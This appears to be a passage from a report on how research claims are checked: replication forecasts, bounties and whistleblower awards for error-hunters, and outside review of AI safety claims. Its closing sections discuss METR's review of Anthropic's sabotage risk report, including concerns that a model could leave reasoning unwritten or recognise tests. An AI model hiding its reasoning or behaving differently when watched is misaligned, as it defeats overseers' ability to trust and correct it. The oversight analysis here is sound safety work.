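The SCORE teams compared the forecasts with the replication results. People had done about as well as the traders in the earlier markets, but the three algorithms couldn't tell which claims would replicate. In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited outside teams to try the same problem with newer software. Some have done better, though not reliably.

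### The human forecasts

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) graded Replication Markets and repliCATS on 37 high-powered replications. Its simplest measure was accuracy, the share of claims for which the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%. Median accuracy was 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (range 59% to 78%). If these 37 claims replicated at the same rate as all the claims SCORE tested, someone who predicted success every time would have scored about 55%.

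These ranges don't allow for luck in which claims the replicators tested. A standard 95% confidence interval for 27 correct forecasts out of 37 (73%) runs from about 57% to 85%. For 25 out of 37 (68%), it runs from about 51% to 80%. The two teams were about two claims apart, so their scores don't show whether betting or group discussion works better. The Center for Open Science announced best results of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. The preprint has those figures the other way round, so one of the documents has probably swapped the teams.

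Accuracy scores a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. A better measure of discrimination, the ability to give higher forecasts to the claims that go on to replicate, is the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, so they ranked about three in four such pairs correctly. If roughly half of the 37 claims replicated, the margin of error is about 0.16 either way.

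Forecasts are well calibrated if claims given a 70% chance of replicating do so about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Thirty-seven claims are too few to check each level, but the average forecast can be compared with the overall replication rate. According to de Menard, the average market forecast was about 55%, compared with the 49% of papers and 55% of claims that replicated. Traders in the earlier markets had overestimated replication rates by 13 or 14 percentage points, so this was an improvement, although the papers that SCORE managed to test were not a random sample.

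It is harder to know how much the traders improved on the opening prices, which already reflected the original p-values. Twardy (2021), who led the team, thought that 80–90% accuracy should be possible. He pointed out that traders in the earlier markets had received no feedback, and that simple models using p-values or the text of a paper did nearly as well as the markets while making different predictions. SCORE didn't really test whether feedback would help, because its traders had to wait years for the outcomes.

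Forecasters who used a similar discussion method on COVID-19 research had comparable results. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), two groups of participants classified 61% and 69% of the tested claims correctly.

Forecasts looked less accurate in a broader comparison. Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, correlated several human and machine forecasts with SCORE's replication outcomes. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.47, with a median of 0.23, compared with 0.58 for market prices in the four early projects. The machine forecasts partly explain the low median. An AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 under the usual assumptions, so the human forecasts were probably near the top of the range and the machine forecasts near the bottom.

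### A market of trading programs

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated SCORE's three algorithms. The distribution of the algorithms' scores was modestly similar to that of the human forecasts, which was much of what DARPA had asked for. But the scores did not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

Pennsylvania State's artificial market copies the human markets. Software extracts 41 features from each paper, such as its p-values, the number of authors, the journal and whether it acknowledges funding. It uses these features as coordinates, so similar papers lie close together. The traders are simple bots, and each starts at the point of a paper whose replication result the team already knows. A bot buys only "will replicate" shares if its paper replicated and only "will not replicate" shares if its paper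 failed.

Suppose the bots used only two features, sample size and p-value. One bot is placed at a study that failed to replicate, with 40 participants and a p-value of 0.04, and another at a study that replicated, with 900 participants and a p-value of 0.001. Each bot buys shares only in papers that fall within a region around it. A new paper with 50 participants and a p-value of 0.03 falls in the first bot's region but not the second's, so the first bot buys "will not replicate" shares. This purchase lowers the price of "will replicate" shares by an amount set by the same logarithmic rule that the human markets used. The regions change with the price, so a bot that buys at one price may stop at another.

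The team trains the bots by running markets on papers with known outcomes. Bots that make money stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies of themselves, which over many rounds favours bots with useful regions.

If a new paper isn't close enough to any bot, no bot trades, the price stays at 0.50, and the paper gets no score. In *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (2021), the system scored only 68 of 192 papers, with 89% accuracy, and left the other 124 (65%) unscored. If coin flips had decided the rest, accuracy across all 192 would have been about 64%. Leaving an unfamiliar paper unscored is better than inventing a number, but it means the 89% can't be compared with the accuracy of people who had to assess every claim.

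*A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot on 12 other papers. When only bots could trade, none traded on five of the papers, and the market's forecasts were right for only two of the other seven. When graduate students traded alongside the bots, their trades moved the prices and drew bots into four of the five inactive markets. The mixed market's forecasts were right for six of the 12 papers. Nine of the 12 findings had replicated, so predicting replication every time would have been more accurate.

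If the regions are small, bots rarely trade. If they are very large, every bot treats every paper as familiar, and the price no longer depends on the paper. For a larger test, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026) chose settings that avoided both extremes in training. They trained the bots on 402 earlier replications and tested them on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields.

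This time the market scored all 30 claims, but every price was between 0.61 and 0.76. In effect, the bots predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did. The average price was 0.67 for claims that replicated and 0.66 for claims that didn't, so the prices were almost useless for telling them apart. The regions may still have been too large for papers unlike those in the training data.

The Brier score is a fuller measure of accuracy. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The bots' score, calculated from the published prices, is 0.249, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%.

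Adding people to the bot markets changed accuracy little. The mixed market was on the correct side of 50% for 16 of the 30 claims, and its Brier score was 0.246. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets mostly matched or beat the bots, because the average unsquared gap between price and outcome was smaller for mixed markets in four of the six fields. That measure rewards extreme prices, as it did in the earlier comparison of markets and surveys. For 15 of the claims, the team also ran markets without bots. Judged by final price, people alone got nine right, bots alone got eight, and the mixture got seven. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

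A system like this also needs to train on many claims whose outcomes are already known. Of the 402 training replications, 351 were in psychology or economics and only five were in education. Nobody has hundreds of AI safety claims with independently tested outcomes, so a similar market for those claims would have very little training data.

### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

SCORE's algorithms mostly date from the early 2020s, and large language models have improved a great deal since. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Launched* announced a public competition with funding from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. Teams from inside or outside universities could enter any automated method. They received training data from earlier replications, drawn from a database of more than 3,000 replication effects.

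In the opening round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They scored each claim from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating, and could submit up to three sets of scores. The organizers ranked the teams by Brier score. The test claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE replications whose results were still unpublished, so teams could not look them up.

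| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |

In round 1, every team's system predicted replication better than random numbers but worse than a constant score of 0.5, which gives every claim even odds. Claims scored near 0.9 replicated about half the time, as did claims scored near 0.1.

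The organizers then released the round 1 outcomes as extra training data and offered prizes of $15,000, $12,000 and $6,750 for round 2. Eight teams returned and seven new ones joined. All 15 beat the constant with their best set of scores. Choosing the best of up to three sets after seeing the results somewhat overstates the teams' accuracy, but the same rule applied in round 1, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

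The Center for Open Science traced the improvement by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty equals r(1 − r), where r is the share of claims that replicate, so it is highest, at 0.25, when half replicate. Resolution measures how much the replication rate differs between claims with high scores and claims with low ones. Calibration error measures how far those rates are from the scores. Uncertainty was almost the same in every round, so the claims in round 2 were not easier in that sense, but resolution and calibration error both improved.

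The scores separated claims that replicated from those that didn't much better in round 2 than in round 1. In round 1, the highest-scoring fifth of claims replicated only four percentage points more often than the lowest-scoring fifth. In round 2, the top fifth replicated 78% of the time and the bottom fifth 33%.

Most scores still weren't much use on their own. Scores centred on about 0.6 for claims that replicated and about 0.5 for claims that failed. The two distributions mostly overlapped, so a reviewer who saw a score of 0.55 would have learned very little about that claim. The scores for failed claims were also too high, since a good forecaster would have put most of them well below 0.5.

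The organizers said that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of evaluating research. With half of all claims replicating, a forecaster could reach 0.20 by sorting them into two equal groups that replicate 72% and 28% of the time, and forecasting those rates. This is a fairly modest standard, since more than a quarter of the claims in the better group would still fail to replicate.

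Round 3 offered smaller prizes ($7,500, $6,000 and $3,375) and used claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only eight of the 15 teams beat the constant forecast. The ranking was fairly accurate, with replication rates of 61% in the top fifth and 29% in the bottom fifth. Calibration was worse, particularly for the claims with the highest scores, which replicated much less often than predicted.

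The organizers suggest that teams had come to expect a replication rate of about 55%, when only 46% of the new claims replicated. This can explain only part of the decline. If a team's forecasts were otherwise well calibrated but all 10 points too high, the error would add 0.10², or 0.01, to its Brier score. That is enough to raise a score from 0.245 to 0.255, but several teams did considerably worse. The programs may also have learned patterns specific to SCORE's papers that didn't carry over to health research. With 41 claims, luck could also explain some of the decline.

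### What a reviewer can do with a forecast

Some critics think such forecasts shouldn't guide checking at all. AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* criticizes a proposal to use machine learning to choose which studies people replicate by hand. The usual reply is that a ranking can be useful without being right about every paper. Reviewers can't check everything, and those who start with the doubtful claims will find more failures for the same effort.

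In round 2, a reviewer who could afford to replicate 26 of the 130 claims would have found about 12 failures by picking at random and about 17 by picking the 26 with the lowest scores, at almost no extra cost. With the round 1 scores, the reviewer would have gained almost nothing over picking at random. Someone therefore has to test a ranking on claims similar to those under review before relying on it.

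About six of the 26 claims with the highest scores in round 2 failed, so a high score isn't enough reason to skip reviewing a claim. A reviewer who checked only the lowest-scoring claims would miss all six. Replicating a few randomly chosen high-scoring claims would show how often they fail. The scores also don't measure importance. A claim that supports a national policy and has a 30% chance of failing may deserve attention before a claim that nobody uses and has a 70% chance of failing.

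A reviewer also can't tell from a forecast of 0.3 whether to look for an error in the sample, the code or the choice of statistical test. Entrants in the Challenge had no access to the original data or code, so their programs couldn't have found a spreadsheet formula that left out five countries. Two papers with the same p-value, sample size and topic will tend to get similar scores even if one contains such a mistake.

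It is also not always clear what a program has learned. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 replicated studies and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports two problems with this work. Some papers appeared more than once in the training data, which can inflate a model's measured accuracy if the same paper is also used to test it. The model's scores also correlated with language style, which doesn't cause a finding to replicate. Style may help rank papers for a while, but authors can change it much more easily than their results. If journals used such scores, the top-ranked papers would increasingly be those whose authors knew what raised the score.

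Replication forecasts may send error-hunters to the wrong papers. Abatayo and colleagues found only weak relationships among reproducibility, robustness and replicability, with correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Education had the highest estimated replication rate but the lowest reproducibility rate, 25%. Economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproducibility rate, 70%. These estimates are uncertain, particularly for education, where the interval for replication runs from 32% to 86%. But if the pattern is real, a program that rated education papers as more likely to replicate than economics papers would steer someone looking for coding mistakes away from education, where published numbers were hardest to reproduce.

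## Paying error-hunters with authorship, salaries or whistleblower awards

Forecasts can suggest which papers to check, but someone still has to search the files for mistakes. ERROR pays reviewers a fee and a bonus, and a review can't begin until the paper's authors agree. Other schemes omit the cash payment, the consent requirement or both. Their rewards range from a beer to more than $30 million, and these different rewards lead people to look for quite different errors.

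### A researcher who pays for errors in his own work

Before he helped to start ERROR, Arslan asked for corrections through an anonymous form on his website, without offering payment. He received one submission, which led to an erratum in *Proceedings B*. He then set aside €2,500 from an open-science fellowship for a bounty on his own papers and published a price list.

| Error | Reward |
|---|---|
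| Typo or missing citation | A beer |
| Code that won't run without adjustments | €10 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the supplement | €10 |
| Result that isn't robust, for example to a reasonable extra control variable | €20 |
| Coding error that changes a number in the paper but no conclusion | €50 |
| Better statistical method that leads to a different conclusion | €100 |
| Coding error that changes a conclusion | €200 |
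| Coding error that changes the main conclusion in the abstract | €400 |

He set the reward for each type of error partly by how objectively someone could establish it. A missing citation can be a serious fault, but he offers only a beer for finding one because a larger reward would tempt both sides to haggle.

Arslan's list therefore pays more for plain mistakes. A coding error that overturns a conclusion earns €200, while a better statistical model that overturns it earns €100. The flaw that ERROR's reviewer found in the police killings paper would earn €100, but only if the reviewer persuaded the author that the new model was better. Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error would earn €50, since it changed a published number but did not by itself change the conclusion.

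Arslan pays more for errors in preprints (drafts posted before journal publication) than for errors in published papers. He can correct a preprint easily, and nobody has yet built much on it. ERROR instead checks well-cited papers, where a correction is harder to get.

Arslan also judges the claims himself. He promises to pay within two months or argue that the reported bug isn't one, and to post a note on his website either way. Judging claims about his own work and paying for the valid ones gives him a conflict of interest. It matters less than it might because rejecting a valid claim would save him at most a few hundred euros, and the person who made it could publish the error elsewhere.

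The rules also keep the cost down. One person can claim for at most five errors, or €760, so the budget would cover three people who each claimed the maximum. He pays once for each type of error, even if it appears in ten places, and gives a beer to a second person who reports a known error.

The main limitation is that few authors would offer such a bounty. Arslan already uses version control, code review and automated tests, so his papers probably have fewer errors than most. He has also decided not to badger his co-authors about the bounty, because he fears scaring people away from working with him.

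### Rechecking a paper in a day

Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, founded the Institute for Replication, which checks papers whether or not their authors volunteer. It does much of this work at its Replication Games. According to the institute's *Games & Events* page, these are one-day events, usually for PhD students and researchers with doctorates, and there have been 85 so far, with more than 3,000 participants in over 25 countries.

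Each small team takes one published paper in its field, runs the authors' code, looks for coding errors, and tries other reasonable analyses or adds new data. In return, participants become co-authors of the studies that pool the teams' reports. Reports on sound papers are as useful to those studies as reports on faulty ones, so a team can earn credit without finding an error. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, in *Behind the Paper*, add that junior researchers learn how leading researchers in their field clean data and justify their methods.

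The teams don't need the authors' consent because they mostly work with data and code that journals have already required authors to post. The institute still writes to the authors to request missing files and clear up discrepancies. It sends them the report before releasing it and publishes any reply with it.

Nobody then issues a verdict, as ERROR's recommender does. The institute supplies a template for the report and advice on its tone, and most reports confirm some findings while questioning others. This avoids many arguments, because no payment depends on whether an error was minor or major. But readers have to decide for themselves whether to trust the paper, using the report and the authors' reply.

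One study combined more than a hundred of these projects, all on recent papers in leading economics and political science journals. *Nature* published it alongside the SCORE results. The University of Ottawa announced that the analyses had reliably stood the test of time, but *Behind the Paper* is more cautious. In the large majority of cases, teams could reproduce the main tables and figures from the authors' files, and outright failures were rare. When teams changed the sample, control variables or estimation method, some findings held up well and others didn't, often within the same paper. All the journals required authors to share data and code, so the high reproducibility rate is weak evidence about journals that don't.

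The institute's checks of recent articles in *Psychological Science* give a better idea of how often such work finds errors. Brodeur and colleagues report that 67 teams checked 64 of the 146 eligible articles. The teams found at least one coding error or inconsistency in the reported statistics in about 63% of the articles they checked, and coding errors in 43%.

In 59.5% of the articles with a problem, every problem was minor. The other 40.5%, about a quarter of all the articles checked, had at least one problem that could affect an estimate, its statistical significance or its interpretation. A bounty on any error would therefore have paid out on nearly two-thirds of the articles checked, and a bounty on potentially consequential errors on about a quarter. Probably fewer still would meet ERROR's test for a major error, because a problem that could affect a result often turns out not to.

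Teams also compared the articles with their preregistrations, the plans that researchers file before a study begins. Fifty of the 67 reports covered preregistered work. In 42 of those, the authors had departed from their plan, and in 17 of those 42 they had disclosed none of the departures. A checker can find this kind of fault by comparing two public documents, without running any code.

Some teams found that the authors' files seemed to have changed after publication, so they couldn't tell whether a discrepancy was in the original files. Any scheme that pays people to find errors has the same problem, because an author could correct the file after hearing of a claim and deny that the error was ever there. Brodeur and colleagues recommend archives that keep a permanent copy of each version.

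Clear instructions also help a team that has only a day. When authors included a clear guide to their files, teams fully reproduced 87.5% of the articles from the final data, compared with about half when the guide was unclear or missing. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the groups are small and that authors who write good guides may be more careful in general.

The larger difficulty is the number of papers. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli say researchers publish about 3 million a year across all fields and argue that manual checking can't keep up. If each of the 3,000 participants had checked a different paper alone, they would have covered 0.1% of one year's output. Brodeur and Barbarioli want AI systems to do much of the work, and the institute has scheduled a "Forensic AI Games" on sports and exercise research for November 2026.

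### Publishing a second opinion

A reanalysis can also earn its author a publication directly. The *Journal of Robustness Reports* publishes reanalyses of findings published elsewhere. Bayesian Spectacles' *Introducing the Diamond Open-Access "Journal of Robustness Reports"* sets out the format. A report has at most 500 words and one table or figure. It must state whether the reanalysts could reproduce the original result, and it must link to the data and code for the reanalysis. The original authors can respond at the same length, and an editor adds a summary.

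The founders kept the format short because they want mainstream journals to copy it. They would like important papers to appear with two or three such reports, each by an independent expert who has analysed the data differently. That would show readers whether a conclusion depended on one team's choices.

Reanalysts can report results selectively, just as authors can. Suppose someone tries ten reasonable models, finds that nine support the paper's result, and writes up only the tenth. The report will be more striking than one that confirms the paper, and everything in it may be correct. Readers can use the published code to reproduce the tenth analysis, but they won't learn from it that the other nine were run.

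Filing a plan in advance protects against this less well in a reanalysis than in a new experiment, because the data are already public and a reanalyst could look at the results before writing the plan. The departures from plan in *Psychological Science* also suggest that many researchers don't closely follow the plans they file. It would be safer if, before anyone had seen a result, an editor chose several analysts and committed to publishing all their reports.

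### Investigators on a grant

The Replication Games and the *Journal of Robustness Reports* both depend on people with other jobs. The Center for Scientific Integrity, the nonprofit that runs the news site Retraction Watch, has instead raised money to pay investigators. Gizmodo's *Million-Dollar Project Aims to Expose Bad Medical Research* describes the center's Medical Evidence Project as a two-year effort with a core team of up to five. Open Philanthropy gave the project $900,000. If all of that went to five salaries, each would be $90,000 a year, so the actual pay must be lower or the team smaller.

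The project looks for flawed or faked medical research that has harmed health guidelines. This is a sensible target because exposing one paper can remove the whole case for a drug. Suppose a guideline committee pools five trials of a drug. In each of four honest trials, 10 of 100 treated patients and 10 of 100 untreated patients die. In a fifth, faked trial, 20 of 400 treated patients die, compared with 60 of 400 untreated ones. Over all five trials, the death rate is 7.5% with the drug and 12.5% without it. Excluding the faked trial makes it 10% in both groups.

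James Heathers announced the project he leads in *Introducing the Medical Evidence Project*, posted on his blog as jamesclaims. He describes it as one of the first formally funded projects in forensic metascience, which means searching published research for signs that something is wrong with it. Politico's *Meet science's new fraud fighter* says that whistleblowers can alert the team through a tip line, and that the team will also build software to vet research faster.

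Some of these checks need only the printed numbers, so an investigator can do them without the authors' data or permission. For example, if 20 patients each give a whole-number pain score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a published average of 3.47 has to be wrong. The printed numbers usually aren't enough to show whether the cause was a typing error or an invented data set.

Salaried investigators get paid even if they spend weeks on a paper that turns out to be sound, so they have less reason to exaggerate than someone whose bonus depends on how severe the errors are. They still have some reason to, because a two-year grant runs out and a list of dangerous papers will impress a funder more than a list of reliable ones. They also have no power over journals or guideline committees, so they have to persuade these bodies to act.

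The Center funds its work through grants, donations and prizes. The Einstein Foundation Berlin (2026) chose it for a €100,000 institutional award recognizing Retraction Watch's work on making retractions more transparent. The Center also runs a Sleuth in Residence Program and introduced the first two participants in May 2025.

In 2026 the Center for Scientific Integrity began giving its own award, named Ctrl-Z after the keyboard shortcut for "undo", to scientists who correct their own published work. The junior award went to Alyssa Smith (Center for Scientific Integrity, 2026). She noticed a small mathematical mistake in her paper about social media while she was a doctoral student looking for a job. While correcting it, she found a much worse one in the code that collected the data. A new analysis supported her original findings, but the changes were so large that she had to retract the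 paper.

An outsider might easily have missed Smith's second error, because someone rerunning her analysis on the same data would have had no reason to question how she collected them. An award to authors can therefore bring out mistakes that outside checkers would struggle to find, but it relies on people willing to risk their careers before they know whether anyone will thank them.

### A share of recovered public money

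The largest rewards come from the US False Claims Act, which Congress didn't write with science in mind. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone has used false claims to get federal money. If the case succeeds, that person receives 15–25% of what the government recovers when the Justice Department takes over the case, and 25–30% when it doesn't.

A suit succeeds only if the defendant knew a statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. Finding an honest coding error therefore earns nothing under the Act, even if the error overturns a paper's conclusions. The person suing starts with their own evidence, but the Justice Department can demand documents and sworn answers from the institution while it investigates. It can also seek up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

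Sholto David, who looks for manipulated images in scientific papers, used the Act against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. According to Retraction Watch's *Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million* (2025), he wrote a blog post in late 2023 about a researcher at another cancer centre, then followed links between co-authors to Dana-Farber. In January 2024 he published his concerns about 58 studies, and the institute soon asked journals to retract six and correct dozens of others. He sued that April, in a complaint that listed 95 studies and named several federal grants whose applications had relied on data from some of them.

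Dana-Farber settled in December 2025 for $15 million. According to the US Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*, David will receive $2,625,000, or 17.5%. The institute admitted that its researchers had used six grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work that led to 14 papers with misrepresented or duplicated images and data. Some used one image to represent different mice or experimental conditions, and others contained images that had been rotated, magnified or stretched. Dana-Farber also admitted that another researcher had won four NIH grants with applications that discussed an article but didn't disclose similar problems in it.

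More than $8.5 million of the settlement was restitution, so the institute paid at most about 1.8 times what it had to restore. The settlement covers 15 of the 95 papers in David's complaint. He may still have been right about the other 80. To recover money, the government has to connect a faulty paper to a particular grant, and the two sides may have settled on the papers where that connection was clearest.

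The settlement also left open whether anyone knew the data were false. The Justice Department says that the claims are only allegations and that nobody has determined liability. On the first group of papers, Dana-Farber admitted that a supervisor had failed to oversee the researchers properly, but not that the supervisor knew the images were false. Eugenie Reich, one of David's lawyers, described this part of the case as about repeated flawed data, not misconduct. A whistleblower can evidently collect a large award without a court deciding whether anyone knew about the false data.

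David started the case without inside access. Reich told Retraction Watch that, unusually, all the evidence was public, and that David contributed by putting it together in a form the authorities could act on. Once the government was investigating, Dana-Farber summarized large amounts of material, produced documents without a subpoena and disclosed further allegations of misconduct, and in return received credit towards a better settlement. ERROR can only ask authors to cooperate, and few have agreed. An institution is more likely to volunteer its files when it knows the government can demand them.

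Few error-hunters could plan on a reward like this. The case took 20 months, which lawyers quoted by Retraction Watch considered very fast, since most take at least three years. A complaint stays sealed during the investigation, so readers may continue to rely on a paper while officials examine it. David had published his concerns before he sued, but another whistleblower might keep quiet to protect a case. Defendants have also recently challenged the Act's whistleblower provisions in court.

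A large settlement can make other institutions more careful. WilmerHale's *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Highlights the Importance of Vetting Federal Grant Applications* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, advises hospitals and universities to check applications for false statements and to warn researchers about the legal risk. But that risk could also discourage researchers from admitting mistakes, since an admission might become evidence. This works against ERROR's aim of making scientists more open about errors, though the credit for cooperation gives institutions some reason to come forward.

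### What the size of the reward does

| Arrangement | Reward | Who decides | Must the authors agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arslan's bounty | From a beer to €400 for each error | The author | Yes, he makes the offer |
| Replication Games | Co-authorship | The team reports, and nobody gives a verdict | No |
| Medical Evidence Project | Pay from a $900,000 grant | The investigators | No |
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the money recovered | A court, or the parties in a settlement | No |

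Retraction Watch puts typical settlements over research misconduct at around $10 million, which would give a whistleblower between $1.5 million and $3 million. The largest it mentions is Duke University's $112.5 million settlement, of which a former laboratory technician received $33.8 million. Even a 1% chance of an award like David's is worth about $26,000 on average, which is several times the most that ERROR would pay a reviewer. But at those odds, 99 people in 100 would get nothing for their work, and few could afford to try.

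Most of the errors that the Replication Games uncover are of little use to someone seeking a whistleblower award, because a miscoded variable or a fragile result is rarely evidence that anyone lied to a funder. Duplicated images are more promising, because they are visible in the published paper and some are hard to explain as accidents. An error-hunter who wanted Arslan's €400 would read the code instead of looking for duplicated images.

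The schemes also differ in whether they reward checks that find no errors. Arslan's bounties and False Claims Act awards go only to people who find something wrong, however thorough the check. Replication Games participants and salaried investigators are rewarded either way, so their reports can show how common errors are among the papers they check. A list of successful bounty claims can't show this, because nobody records the papers in which hunters found no errors.

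Under the False Claims Act, the award also depends on the amount of federal money involved, not on how much harm the error did. A whistleblower could receive millions for exposing a stretched image in a little-read paper if it helped to win large grants, but nothing for exposing a faked trial that misled doctors around the world if no federal money was involved. Likewise, an AI developer's safety claim could come under the Act only if the developer had made it to obtain or keep federal money.

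## How outsiders review AI safety claims today

Outsiders review some AI safety claims, although few such claims are likely to end up in court under the False Claims Act. The reviewers are mostly small research organizations that work by agreement with the developer. How much they can establish depends partly on what it would take to prove a claim wrong.

### Four kinds of safety claim

The imaginary developer of Model M, the website chatbot, could make four quite different claims about it.

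| Kind of claim | Example | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement on a fixed model | Model M solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises | Rerunning the exercises gives another number, or the exercises are faulty |
| Inference from tests to deployment | Model M can't help an amateur break into a real network | An amateur gets in with its help |
| Forecast about use | Fewer than 50 customers will try this next year | Next year's records show more |
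| Claim about untested conditions | Model M would refuse even if nobody could monitor it | Someone creates those conditions and it complies |

A measurement is the easiest kind of claim to check if the checker has the test and the same version of the model, but without them even a simple number can be impossible to check. In late 2026 OpenAI published perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, for a series of its successive models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the scores come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside can verify them.

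Test scores can all be right and still lead to wrong conclusions about how a model will perform in deployment. Customers may give the model better tools than the testers did, or let it try a task a thousand times and keep the best attempt.

Waiting will settle a forecast about what happens when an AI system is used, much as new data settled the replication bets. Waiting works well for common events, but a year without a disaster is weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 5%. The developer therefore gives a year without one a 99.9% chance, and the critic gives it 95%. If the year passes without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now favour the developer's by only 51 to 49.

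Good test results can't prove a claim about untested conditions, though a single bad result can refute it, because each time testers add a missing condition, a critic can name another. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work. A prediction market would have trouble with such a claim because traders would have no agreed outcome to settle their bets.

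A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, usually combines several of these claims. A reviewer may be able to confirm its measurements but have only an opinion about the rest.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried out such an argument in 2025 as practice for assessments that company policy might later require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) focused on Claude Opus 4 and assessed the risk that the company's models would act against Anthropic's wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

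Their case rested on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide what it had done during them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Testers can largely measure the first, but the other two depend on how the model would behave in situations nobody had tested.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process. Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team on 20 August 2025, and both organizations published their reports ten weeks later.

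Anthropic showed METR the full report, including the passages it planned to remove from the public version. It also shared a draft review by one of its teams, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and internal evidence about whether the model had crossed a capability threshold. METR could ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared chat channel and discuss an early version of the model with Apollo Research, another testing organization.

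METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that no training had quietly reduced the abilities under test. METR asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees see the answers. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them, to check for misrepresentation. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that person's account roughly matched the company's.

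The most useful result came from a follow-up question by METR. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied on this text to spot bad intentions. If training had penalized the model for writing suspicious things, harmless-looking reasoning would be weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first said this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

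METR graded its objections by their effect on the report's main conclusion, as ERROR does. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue raised real doubt about one of the claims but didn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have changed it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical ones. The difference doesn't equal the number of corrections, because some issues in the published version were new and Anthropic had also fixed problems that METR raised in conversation.

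Two of the three significant issues were about whether Anthropic's checks would reveal hidden intentions. METR thought the model could have learned to leave some of its reasoning unwritten, or to recognize a test without showing it. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage. METR still agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it rated and mostly agreed with the other two.

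METR could tolerate its doubts partly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable, even if the doubts stay the same.

The review also depended heavily on trust. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another, and it had to assume good faith in many other answers. A developer that wanted to mislead the reviewers could probably have done so.

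METR and Anthropic had a confidentiality agreement, so Anthropic read METR's review before publication, and it made no changes. METR says both sides understood informally that Anthropic was checking for leaks of confidential information, not approving the conclusions. METR doesn't say in the review whether anyone paid for the work, and mentions no bonus for finding problems.

METR has since reviewed Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, for which it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR 2026). It published two versions of that review, one for each draft of Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences between them. In May it did the same for Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems automating AI research (METR 2026). Readers can now compare the versions, whereas readers of the 2025 review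 had to rely on METR's totals for what had changed.

### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It centred on a measurement of a fixed model, which should have been easier to settle than an argument about hidden intentions.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long a human expert would take. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates the expert's time for each task in a large set, then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

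p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes an expert t hours, and k controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

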